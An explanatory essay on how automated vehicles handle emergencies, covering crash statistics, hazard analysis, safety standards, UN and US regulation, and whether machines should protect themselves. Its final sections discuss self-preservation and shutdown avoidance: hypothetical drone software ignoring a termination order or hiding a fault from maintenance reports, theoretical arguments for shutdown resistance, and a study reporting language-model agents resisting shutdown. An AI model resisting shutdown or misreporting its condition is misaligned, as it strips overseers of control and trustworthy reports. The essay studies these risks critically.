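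Crash records have the opposite limitation. They leave out conflicts that ended without a crash, so they can't show directly how crashes were avoided. The types of crash still give some clues, because the largest reductions are in crashes that a driver can prevent by keeping a sensible speed and distance. In single-vehicle crashes, where there is no other driver to start the conflict, Waymo had two with injuries, compared with 72 expected at the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

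This suggests that much of Waymo's advantage comes from ordinary driving before any emergency begins, although faster reactions probably contribute too. Other drivers also run into the back of Waymo's cars less often than they do human-driven cars, which suggests that false activations are uncommon, since frequent hard braking for no reason should make these crashes more common.

### What automatic emergency braking adds

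Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars comes closer to isolating the second effect, because it helps only once an emergency has begun. Waymo estimates that it prevents about 50% of crashes in which the equipped car hits the car ahead. Since these make up about a quarter of all crashes, the system would prevent roughly one crash in eight.

Waymo has no incentive to overstate the figure, because it uses it to show how much more its own cars achieve. But the insurance results are also consistent with a modest overall effect. Comparing the two sets of reductions implies that the recent cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole human-driven fleet. Emergency braking can't account for all of that difference, because newer cars also have other safety features and different owners. Some of the older cars in the comparison also had emergency braking,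 which would hide part of its effect.

Waymo also states that driver assistance does not yet significantly reduce crashes at junctions or with pedestrians and cyclists. In those crashes, the other party often crosses the car's path, so the system has less time to detect them than it would have for a car ahead in the same lane. The US braking standard addresses part of this gap by including tests with pedestrians in the dark.

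## Hazard analysis, standards and law

Crash records show how an emergency function performed only after its release, so the developer must first argue from analysis and tests that the function is safe enough. This is hard to show for evasive steering, because a swerve can prevent a crash or cause a new one.

### From hazards to test scenarios

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) works through the example of a car approaching a T-junction where a truck blocks the road. It first lists the hazards, which include the truck and mistakes by the steering function, such as missing a pedestrian, reacting to an object that isn't there or starting too late.

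They also rank the possible losses on seven levels, from a dissatisfied customer through damage to the car to injury and death. Only injury and death count as irreversible. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reserves aggressive swerves for cases where there is a threat of irreversible loss and gentler manoeuvres would fail, because the outcome of an aggressive swerve is harder to predict.

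The next step comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation, even if every component works. It checks each command for four kinds of error:

| Error | Evasive steering at the junction |
|---|---|
| No command when one is needed | The car hits the truck or another road user |
| A command when none is needed | The car swerves for nothing, and loses control or is hit from behind |
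| Wrong time or order | The car swerves too late, or into oncoming traffic |
| Wrong duration | The car straightens before it is past the truck, or stays too long in an unsafe lane |

The team then models how the emergency develops, as a set of states with events that move the car from one to another. In simplified form:

1. **Detected.** The software has found an obstacle and evaluates the risk. If the risk is low, the car drives on.
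2. **Avoidable.** A collision is imminent, but a swerve can still prevent it. If the swerve works, the car returns to normal driving.
3. **Unavoidable.** There is no way past, or the swerve has failed.
4. **Mitigated.** The car makes the impact less severe, for example by turning a head-on collision into a glancing one.
5. **Post-incident.** The car switches on its hazard lights and alerts the emergency services.

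Each move between states needs at least one test. For example, engineers could test the move from avoidable to unavoidable by putting a patch of ice halfway through the swerve. The full method divides speed, grip, time to collision and other conditions into ranges. It requires tests in every tracked combination of ranges, at the boundaries between ranges and for every unsafe command.

The last state deserves more attention. One of the paper's examples of a post-incident response is an immediate pull-over, the manoeuvre in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a trapped woman in 2023. A fuller model would include a state for when the car has hit somebody and can't tell where they are, where the only permitted action is to stay still.

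### What the simulations tested

Arab and colleagues ran 1,880 simulations of the junction. The main set covers 1,165 combinations of speed (30 to 72 km/h) and time to collision (0.25 to 2.95 s), all on a road with excellent grip. Braking alone avoided the truck in 45% of these combinations, and steering strategies avoided it in 81%. Steering always succeeded when the time to collision was more than 1.3 s.

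These percentages count every combination in the test grid equally, so they don't describe traffic. Adding more cases with plenty of time would raise both figures. The paper proposes weighting cases by how often they occur on the road, but the reported results are unweighted.

The average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h with braking to about 9 km/h with steering, which the paper equates to 75% less kinetic energy. That figure comes from squaring the average speeds. If the averages count avoided collisions as zero, as they appear to, the remaining collisions averaged about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with steering. The average energy then falls by only about a third, ignoring the spread of speeds within each group.

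More surprisingly, only 1.9% of the combinations led to a collision that the car could mitigate but not avoid. At this junction, a car with enough time to reduce the impact nearly always had enough to avoid the collision. A few hand-picked tests could easily have missed this, which is a good argument for the dense grid. But the result depends on the shape of the junction, and a narrower road might give a different one. In eight extra runs with different gaps beside the truck, neither avoidance swerve worked in the narrow gap.

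The paper also reports covering 100% of hazards and unsafe commands, meaning that every item on the list is linked to a scenario. This is useful for an auditor but doesn't show that the function handles them all. The simulations assumed that the sensors had located the truck correctly, and the paper reports no run in which the road was clear and the car had to avoid swerving. False activation, the second error in the table, therefore remains untested.

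The statistical part of the method is also still a proposal. The paper's formula requires 738 independent runs to measure the success rate in one combination to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Covering all 1,165 combinations would take about 860,000 runs, and the team ran each combination once. The simulations provide good evidence about the geometry of a swerve but very little evidence about whether a real car would swerve at the right moment.

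### What the car standards cover

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means people can hardly control the hazard). The sum of the three ratings determines the required level of rigour, from A for a sum of 7 to D for a sum of 10. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

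If a fault makes the car swerve into oncoming traffic, the severity is 3, the exposure is 4 because cars routinely meet oncoming traffic, and the controllability is 3 because nobody could correct the swerve in time. The sum is 10, or level D. If a fault instead prevents a necessary swerve, the severity and controllability are the same, but the exposure may be only 1 because such emergencies are so rare. The sum is then 7, or level A. The standard therefore requires much more protection against a needless swerve than against a missing one. The designers of Auto GCAS similarly put "do no harm" ahead of preventing crashes.

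Controllability normally means how well the driver or other people involved could avoid the harm. Arab and colleagues redefined it in 2024 as how well the car's own manoeuvring system could do so. This makes sense for a car without a driver, but it risks circular reasoning if engineers assume the system works when they decide how rigorously to check it.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misinterprets its surroundings, which ISO 26262 doesn't address. Investigators found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash, and Uber's software in Tempe followed its design when it discarded the woman's earlier positions. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality, and the standard also includes foreseeable misuse. Developers look for conditions that trigger a wrong response, such as low sun or an unusual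 load on a lorry, then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

ISO 21448 doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so the developer has to choose and defend one. To show with 95% confidence that a car swerves needlessly less than once per 10 million km, the developer has to test it for about 30 million km without a needless swerve. The software can accumulate this distance without controlling the car, by recording when it would have swerved.

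ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before a full international standard. It covers the whole life of a trained model, including the choice of training data, error analysis, testing, and monitoring after release. This fills a gap, because a network can fail when its training data lacks pictures of wheelchairs at night, and inspecting its code wouldn't reveal the omission. But the specification doesn't set a required accuracy or amount of data.

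UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the topics that the argument must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Part of a safety case for evasive steering might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car swerves only when braking can't prevent the collision | Simulations and track tests close to that limit | A wrong estimate of the grip |
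| The space beside the car is empty | Sensor tests in rain, glare and darkness | A cyclist hidden behind a van |
| A single fault can't cause a swerve | Deliberately introduced faults | Two computers sharing one power supply |
| Needless swerves are rare enough | Distance driven with the function only recording | A software update or a new city |

The last column matters most because developers tend to collect evidence that supports their claims. A safety case also depends on who reviews it. An assessor who is paid by the developer and sees only the documents the developer selects may miss the case of the hidden cyclist.

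### Why a monitor is easier to certify

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft enters service. The usual software standard, DO-178C, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would be worse. At the strictest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must trace every requirement to the code and all code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

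A simple monitor suits this process. For example, it might take over if the sensor data are valid, the car is moving and the distance left is shorter than the stopping distance. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four well-chosen tests can show that each one affects the decision. A reviewer can also read the whole rule and check it against the physics.

The process reveals little about a neural network. Its code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so a few images can run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and engineers cannot trace any of them to a requirement such as "detect pedestrians". Mathematical proofs can help with small networks like those for ACAS Xu, which have five inputs each, but a camera image supplies millions of inputs. Designs that follow ASTM F3269 therefore put the strictest requirements on the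 monitor and the recovery controller.

The objection is that safety then depends entirely on the monitor's sensors and limits. The rule above is easy to certify only if the monitor receives the correct distance and stopping distance. A monitor for evasive steering must also establish that the next lane is empty. If it relies on a neural network for that, safety again depends on a component that nobody could certify.

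A monitor's limits matter as much as its code. A car travelling at 50 km/h must start braking at least 0.71 s before it would hit an obstacle on a road with excellent grip, and at least 2.4 s before on a road with 30% of that grip. On the more slippery road, a monitor that assumed excellent grip would act more than 1.5 s too late, even if its code were flawless.

This objection seems right for cars, but a monitor can still be useful. It requires less of its sensors than the planner does because it only has to detect whether something solid is in the way. It can also treat missing data as danger, though this causes more false activations. The objection is weaker where the monitor can use a stored map, as Auto GCAS does. With or without a map, certification of the monitor's logic shouldn't be taken as proof that the car can detect a child.

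### Emergency manoeuvres in UN rules

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways and similar roads, with a driver who must take over on request. It defines an emergency manoeuvre as one the system performs when the vehicle is at imminent risk of collision, to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision. For a car at 50 km/h, that means a stationary obstacle less than about 19 m away.

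The regulation also contains a numerical test for cars that cut in. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The minimum time to collision is the shortest at which braking at 6 m/s² can still prevent a crash, plus 0.35 s for latency. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 1.18 s. If another car cuts in with less time than this, a collision doesn't breach the requirement.

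The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, extends to cars that need no driver. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the draft of a parallel text, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft set no numerical performance requirements.

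#### Adopted in June, but not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for both texts. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the vote on Regulation 185 and approved it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under that agreement, countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals.

The legal procedure for adopting Regulation 185 was still running in December, although news reports called the rules adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027.

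The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that each country can choose to turn into domestic law. It falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. China already has a mandatory standard, which applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The EU also has its own approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, which requires manufacturers to supply documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" (EUR-Lex).

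#### The competent and careful driver

Under Regulation 185, a system's safety must be "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises draft guidance from July 2026. The guidance treats this driver as a general concept, and manufacturers explain how they define and apply it, taking account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, another comparison of behaviour or a combination of methods, and no method is presumed better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) says the UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

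This freedom makes the test adaptable but weak, because the choice of reference driver can decide the result. Regulation 157 contains a reference driver model for situations where another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 16 m in that time. If a manufacturer applied the same delays to a pedestrian who steps out 12 m ahead, its reference driver would hit the pedestrian at full speed. A robotaxi could also hit the pedestrian at full speed and still match the reference driver.

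A "careful" driver slows down before passing a van that could hide a pedestrian, so a fair comparison has to begin before the pedestrian appears. If approval authorities accept comparisons that start only once the conflict has begun, they will test only competence, not care.

#### Unfinished parts

Governments are already working on amendments. In papers from autumn 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the UK points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan warns that when a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands proposes to regulate AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, without requiring a new approval for every model update.

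Where a car may stop also remains unsettled. In July, the group drafting the guidance removed a passage on the chosen stopping place and postponed dealing with cases where that place contributes to a collision. This is a serious omission for a rule about emergencies, because stopping in a fast lane can be very dangerous.

Monitoring after release could reveal some of these problems, but crashes are too rare to give an early warning. The European Commission therefore tested near-miss measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored lower, at 0.832, perhaps partly because it misses tailgating.

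### US federal practice

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The steps since then have been plans, proposals and voluntary guidance. FMVSS 127 will set numerical tests for automatic braking, but it doesn't cover anything else a driverless car has to do in an emergency. For those other tasks, NHTSA relies mainly on defect investigations and recalls, as it did with Cruise, usually after something has gone wrong.

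The US vote for the UN text doesn't change this by itself. Countries that accept the 1998 agreement are expected to start a domestic process and to explain in writing if they can't incorporate the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, but deciding whether a safety case is convincing requires judgment.

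The US government is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. NHTSA plans to seek comment on ways to assess the cars' performance and expects to produce objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Such tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, but developers can tune a car to pass them, and they can't cover dangers that nobody anticipated. Using fixed tests for familiar emergencies and a safety case for the rest would probably work better than either alone.

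NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, behaviour after a crash and encounters with emergency crews, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Passengers in a car without a brake pedal could not brake if the software failed to.

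## Self-preservation as a goal

The standards for automated vehicles exist to protect people, and they treat the vehicle itself as property. A car that avoids a crash also saves itself, so people may describe its emergency behaviour as a survival instinct. "Survival" can refer to the people inside the vehicle, the people outside it or the machine. Hard braking usually protects all three, but sometimes protecting a person requires damaging the vehicle. For example, a car may be able to miss a pedestrian only by scraping along a wall at 20 km/h, which wrecks the bodywork but hardly endangers a belted passenger and may save the pedestrian's life. A delivery drone has nobody inside, so the choice is between protecting the machine and protecting the people below.

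### People inside and people outside

Germany's transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission to write rules for automated driving. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), gives protecting human life top priority when harm is unavoidable, and says software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The car is property, so its survival ranks below everybody's safety. The commission recognised that damage to property can also hurt people, as when a tanker spills oil or a city loses its electricity, but it kept the simple ranking because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

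The rules for choosing between people are less complete. They forbid any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and they forbid sacrificing one person to save several. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable if it lowers the risk for every road user equally. The commission compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when it can save only some of the people already in danger.

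One of the commission's examples is a car on a hillside road that can avoid children playing ahead only by driving over a cliff. The commission holds that nobody has a duty to give up their own life for others, so passengers' safety doesn't automatically rank below that of people outside. It also holds that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. A car that mounts a pavement and hits a bystander to save its passenger clearly breaks that rule. It is unclear whether the hillside car sacrifices the children if it brakes in its lane and still hits them. The commission concludes that nobody can program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question.

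A dispute over the same issue had broken out just as the commission began work. On 7 October 2016, *Car and Driver* reported that future self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants first, according to Motor Authority. The magazine quoted Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance and active safety, as saying "Save the one in the car". He argued, as Morris (2016) also reports, that if the only thing you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, you should prevent that one.

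Mercedes soon said that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints the official statement from Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, which says that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, that the company had never decided in favour of occupants, and that choosing one person over another is illegal in Germany. *Car and Driver* had not heard of any error when Jalopnik contacted it, and without a transcript it's hard to tell what von Hugo meant.

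The argument for putting passengers first because a car can save them with more certainty is weaker than it sounds. In most city crashes, belts and airbags make passengers fairly certain to survive, so they are seldom the ones in danger of dying, while pedestrians have no such protection. The argument is stronger when a lorry is coming head-on and the effect of a swerve on other people is uncertain.

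*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) argues that the law must settle these choices and that manufacturers must stop making announcements like the one attributed to Mercedes. Manufacturers have a conflict of interest because they sell cars to passengers, not pedestrians. Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act builds on the commission's rules and requires an accident-avoidance system, but Kirchmair thinks it should regulate dilemmas more fully.

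### Why a machine should protect itself at all

A vehicle should still try to avoid damage. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger without any sign of panic. A machine with no self-protection would run out of power, overheat, bump into things and never go for repairs, which wastes money. A broken-down car can also block a road, and a drone with a dead battery can fall on somebody, so a machine often has to protect itself to protect people.

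Fisher values a machine's "mind" highly and its body only modestly. This makes self-protection even less important for a drone, because the operator has copies of the software, so a crash destroys only some hardware and perhaps the data from the last flight.

The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation". They base this on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their temperature, energy and other internal conditions within the limits they need to survive. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* sets out the reasoning. A robot that people keep charged, connected and at the right temperature doesn't need to look after itself, so it doesn't need feelings, which signal that something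 needs repair. If the robot could sense its own vulnerability, it would have a reason to avoid threats that its designers hadn't listed.

This proposal for producing flexible behaviour might suit a robot that has to work alone for years, but it fits a robotaxi poorly. The operator already looks after the car, and temperature and battery monitors can detect internal faults without a general goal of survival. Making survival a meta-goal would also place it above the car's other goals, whereas the German rules rank the machine's survival near the bottom.

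Self-protection is especially useful in military aircraft. In late 2025, an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, through evasive manoeuvres against simulated missiles in the Have Remy project. Defense One (2026) quotes a Lockheed Martin manager as saying that the aircraft responded in a way that would "keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft". When a pilot is aboard, protecting the aircraft usually protects the pilot too. But an uncrewed aircraft might do better to accept a hit if evading the missile would send it towards a crewed aircraft.

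Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and good transfer from simulation to flight. It doesn't give the share of missiles evaded, and participants told *Aerospace America* that evasion was impossible in some scenarios and was not what they were measuring. In one flight, the software turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats. The crew took back control after each encounter, or earlier if the aircraft exceeded its safety limits, so self-protection was a narrow task with a definite end.

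### A delivery rover chased by a drone

*Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) tests self-preservation in a simulated ground rover. The ideas come from prey animals, which flee, zigzag, hide, play dead or shed a limb. A delivery robot, for example, could shed its parcel to distract a thief, or shut down for a while when children harass it. In the simulation, the rover could flee, zigzag or hide while a drone chased it.

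The rover calculates its danger from four scores with equal weight:

risk = ¼ × (distance score + sound score + speed score + battery score)

For the distance score, the software computes 100/d every second, where d is the distance to the drone in metres, and calculates how fast the last five values have risen. If the drone is moving away, the score is zero. The software handles sound and speed in a similar way, but the simulated sound level is just 60/d, so it adds no information and distance in effect counts twice. The battery score rises as the charge falls, much as hunger changes how an animal responds to a predator.

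The rover normally drives at 0.5 m/s. When the risk reaches a threshold, it flees towards its destination at 1 m/s. At a higher threshold it zigzags, and at the highest it heads for a fixed refuge. The drone flies at 0.5 m/s and catches the rover if it gets within 15 cm. A "persistent" drone never stops chasing, while a "cautious" one turns back to save its battery. Chiu and colleagues ran each combination from the same 150 random starting layouts.

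| Drone | Rover's behaviour | Reached its destination | Caught | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Flee, zigzag or hide | 116 | 32 | 2 |
| Persistent | Flee only | 138 | 12 | 0 |
| Persistent | No self-protection | 138 | 11 | 1 |
| Cautious | Flee, zigzag or hide | 143 | 6 | 1 |
| Cautious | Flee only | 145 | 2 | 3 |
| Cautious | No self-protection | 145 | 5 | 0 |

The full set of behaviours nearly tripled the number of captures by the persistent drone. It saved the rover in 8 of the 11 layouts where an unprotected rover was caught, but led to capture in 29 where the unprotected rover had got through. Heading for the refuge sometimes took the rover closer to the drone. The risk score also rose and fell, so the rover kept switching between heading for the refuge and heading for its destination, and got stuck while the drone caught up. Hysteresis or latching is meant to prevent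 this chatter. Fleeing alone made almost no difference, and the gap between two and five captures by the cautious drone is too small to mean much.

Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are mixed but conclude that self-preservation is beneficial, partly because they count a greater distance from the drone as a success. With fleeing alone, the distance grew in 114 of the 138 runs in which the persistent drone failed to catch the rover. However, a fleeing rover drives twice as fast, and they did not test one that always drove at 1 m/s, so speed alone might explain the extra distance.

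The risk score may also be faulty. Chiu and colleagues describe each score as lying between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1, but the published thresholds are 0.2 for fleeing, 30 for zigzagging and 40 for hiding. The rover still zigzagged in 59 of the 150 runs against the persistent drone. The printed formula for the rate of increase divides by the spread of the scores instead of the spread of the times, as an ordinary slope would, so values rising five times as fast give a fifth of the risk. If the simulator used this formula, a slow approach would have produced the highest risk scores, which could explain both the high totals and some of the badly timed behaviour.

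The experiment is therefore weak evidence against self-preservation in general, but it shows that extra defensive behaviours can make a machine less safe. It also leaves out harm to other people. A rover that doubles its speed and zigzags along a pavement could hurt a passer-by, and its risk score would not include that harm.

### When people attack or block a robotaxi

A robotaxi under attack may stay where it is while someone is standing nearby. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a *New York Times* story reprinted by The Star, describes an attack on a Waymo car carrying three people in San Francisco in January 2026. A man stopped the car, punched its windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The passengers called 911 and Waymo. The company told them that it would not direct the car away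 while somebody was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

In a similar incident in the same city on 9 May 2026, one man grabbed the bumper of a Waymo car, and the car stayed still while two men climbed on it and smashed its windows. Remote support declined the passenger's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). The passenger may have been cut by glass and later sought therapy.

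Other people have blocked the cars without damaging them. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo on Mission Street and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, KQED reported. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded a car, banged on its windows and left after about five minutes. The passenger in that car told the *Times* that he felt safe, because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The woman on Mission Street felt like "a sitting duck" but still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing services with drivers. Waymo called the January attack rare.

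The car's behaviour puts the safety of people outside, including the attacker, ahead of the passengers and the machine. When the car is empty, this is clearly right. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people spray-painted Waymo cars and set some on fire (SFist, 2026). Driving through a crowd to save the cars would not have been justified, however many burned.

With passengers aboard, the choice is harder. The German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people may not protect someone who is smashing the windows. A human driver would probably edge away, but software would first have to tell an attacker from a drunk, a child or somebody asking for help. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 a person stands close in front of the car, and that the software mistakes 1% of them for attackers. The cars would then move towards 150 harmless people a year. The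 Cruise crash of 2023, in which a robotaxi dragged a trapped woman, also shows why a car shouldn't move while a person is holding on to it.

But refusing to move whenever anyone is nearby seems too strict, because driving towards a person is very different from driving away from one. If the road behind is empty and nobody is touching the car, it could reverse at 3 km/h. With a latency of 0.2 s and braking at 5 m/s², it could stop within 24 cm if somebody stepped behind it. An attack that lasts minutes leaves time for a remote operator to check the cameras and approve the move. Reversing might have helped in January, but it would not have helped while the man in May was holding the bumper, or in a 2024 case in which a man tried to cover the sensors of a car with passengers inside.

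Locked doors are also a good default only while the car is the safest place to be. If somebody sets an occupied car on fire, the passengers have to get out, whatever happens to the car and even if the attacker is still there.

### What happens if survival comes first

Suppose a failing drone can reach only a river or a street. If it ditches in the river, it is certain to be lost but will almost certainly hurt nobody. If it lands in the street, it will probably survive but may hit someone.

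| Option | Chance of losing the drone | Chance of injuring someone |
|---|---|---|
| Ditch in the river | 100% | 0.01% |
| Land in the street | 10% | 2% |

A drone whose highest goal is its own survival picks the street, while one that strictly ranks people's safety first picks the river. The first drone would pick the street even if someone were certain to be injured, because it considers the risk of injury only when both options give it the same chance of survival.

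A weighted sum can go either way. If an injury counts as much as losing k drones, the expected costs are

river: 1 + 0.0001k  
street: 0.1 + 0.02k

Landing in the street has a lower expected loss when k is below 0.9/0.0199, or about 45. In 1,000 such failures, it would save 900 drones and injure about 20 more people.

Even a sensible company could end up with a low k, because k depends on the price of the drone. If the company values an injury at $1 million, a $10,000 drone has a k of 100 and goes into the river, while a $100,000 drone has a k of 10 and lands in the street. The same software therefore puts people at greater risk to save a more expensive machine. The company could avoid this by leaving the drone's value out of the calculation until the risk to people is within a fixed limit.

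The same goal causes trouble in less dramatic situations. Suppose the drone is drifting towards a crowd and its operator orders it to terminate the flight. The software estimates a 30% chance of regaining control. Termination would probably destroy the drone, so it is more likely to survive if it keeps flying. Software that puts the drone's survival first will therefore ignore the order, without considering the risk to the crowd.

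Making survival the top goal also causes more false alarms. If the costs are compared as they were for emergency braking, software that treats losing the machine as 9,999 times as bad as a needless escape should react whenever the probability of a real threat exceeds 0.01%. The machine will then flee from almost anyone who walks towards it, and each escape risks hitting somebody.

A machine that ranks its own survival above every other goal should avoid useful work, just as a delivery drone that strictly ranked human safety first would stay in its hangar. If each delivery carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the drone, 10,000 deliveries carry a chance of about 10%. A reward for deliveries would matter only when the options were equally safe for the drone. If the software controlled its own maintenance reports, it would also protect itself better by omitting a cracked rotor if reporting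 it meant being scrapped.

### Self-preservation that nobody programmed

Engineers can avoid these problems by not making survival a goal, but some researchers argue that a survival goal can arise from other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the off switch. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes the same point about a robot whose goal is to play good chess. He argues that the robot would also have reasons to acquire resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal.

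Omohundro reports that audiences objected, sometimes furiously, that the argument treats machines as human or holds only for evolved or emotional systems. He replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. He admits exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

His reply answers the complaint about emotions, since the argument doesn't rely on fear. It still assumes that the system can predict how being switched off would affect its goal, that it can act to prevent this, and that the benefit of doing so outweighs the downsides. An ordinary chess program fails all of these conditions. It searches through legal moves, none of which can stop someone from switching it off, so it can play superb chess without protecting itself.

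*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises two mathematical versions of the argument. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that if shutdown is permanent, avoiding it is the best long-run choice under most possible reward functions, because shutdown cuts off every other outcome. For example, suppose a system can end up in any of five lasting situations, one of which is being switched off, and each is given a random value. Being switched off has the highest value one time in five, so avoiding it is best the other four times. With 100 situations, avoiding it is best 99% of the time.

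Engineers don't choose goals at random, so a result about most reward functions doesn't show what happens with the few that people would actually write. The result also describes a system that makes the best possible choices over a long future, and a trained neural network may not choose optimally or plan that far ahead. Still, the result shows that staying switched on is useful for so many goals that engineers shouldn't expect a system to be indifferent to shutdown by default.

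Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a game between a machine and a person who can switch it off. If the machine is certain of its objective, it gains by disabling the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. If it is unsure what the person wants, it can gain by leaving the switch alone.

Suppose a drone's plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its operator and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Doing nothing is worth zero. The table compares going ahead regardless with letting the operator stop the plan.

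| The software's estimate | Goes ahead regardless | Operator decides, never wrong | Operator decides, wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure the plan is good | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 100% sure the plan is good | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The uncertain drone does better if it leaves the switch working, as long as the operator is wrong less than a third of the time. The certain drone loses a point by doing so, because it calculates that the operator can only make mistakes. Relying on uncertainty has a weakness, because the uncertainty may disappear as the software gathers data, and the software can be certain and wrong. Cruise's software pulled the car over because it placed the woman beside the car, when she was underneath it.

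Zhang and colleagues found empirical evidence of self-preservation in agents built on language models, which sometimes act to prevent or delay their own shutdown, replacement or restriction.

None of this applies to a fixed braking routine, which takes in a distance and a speed and outputs a braking force. It doesn't represent the off switch, has no command that affects the switch, and doesn't compare futures in which it is running with futures in which it is off. A planner that chooses paths for the next ten seconds is much more like the chess program than Russell's coffee machine, even if it uses a large neural network.

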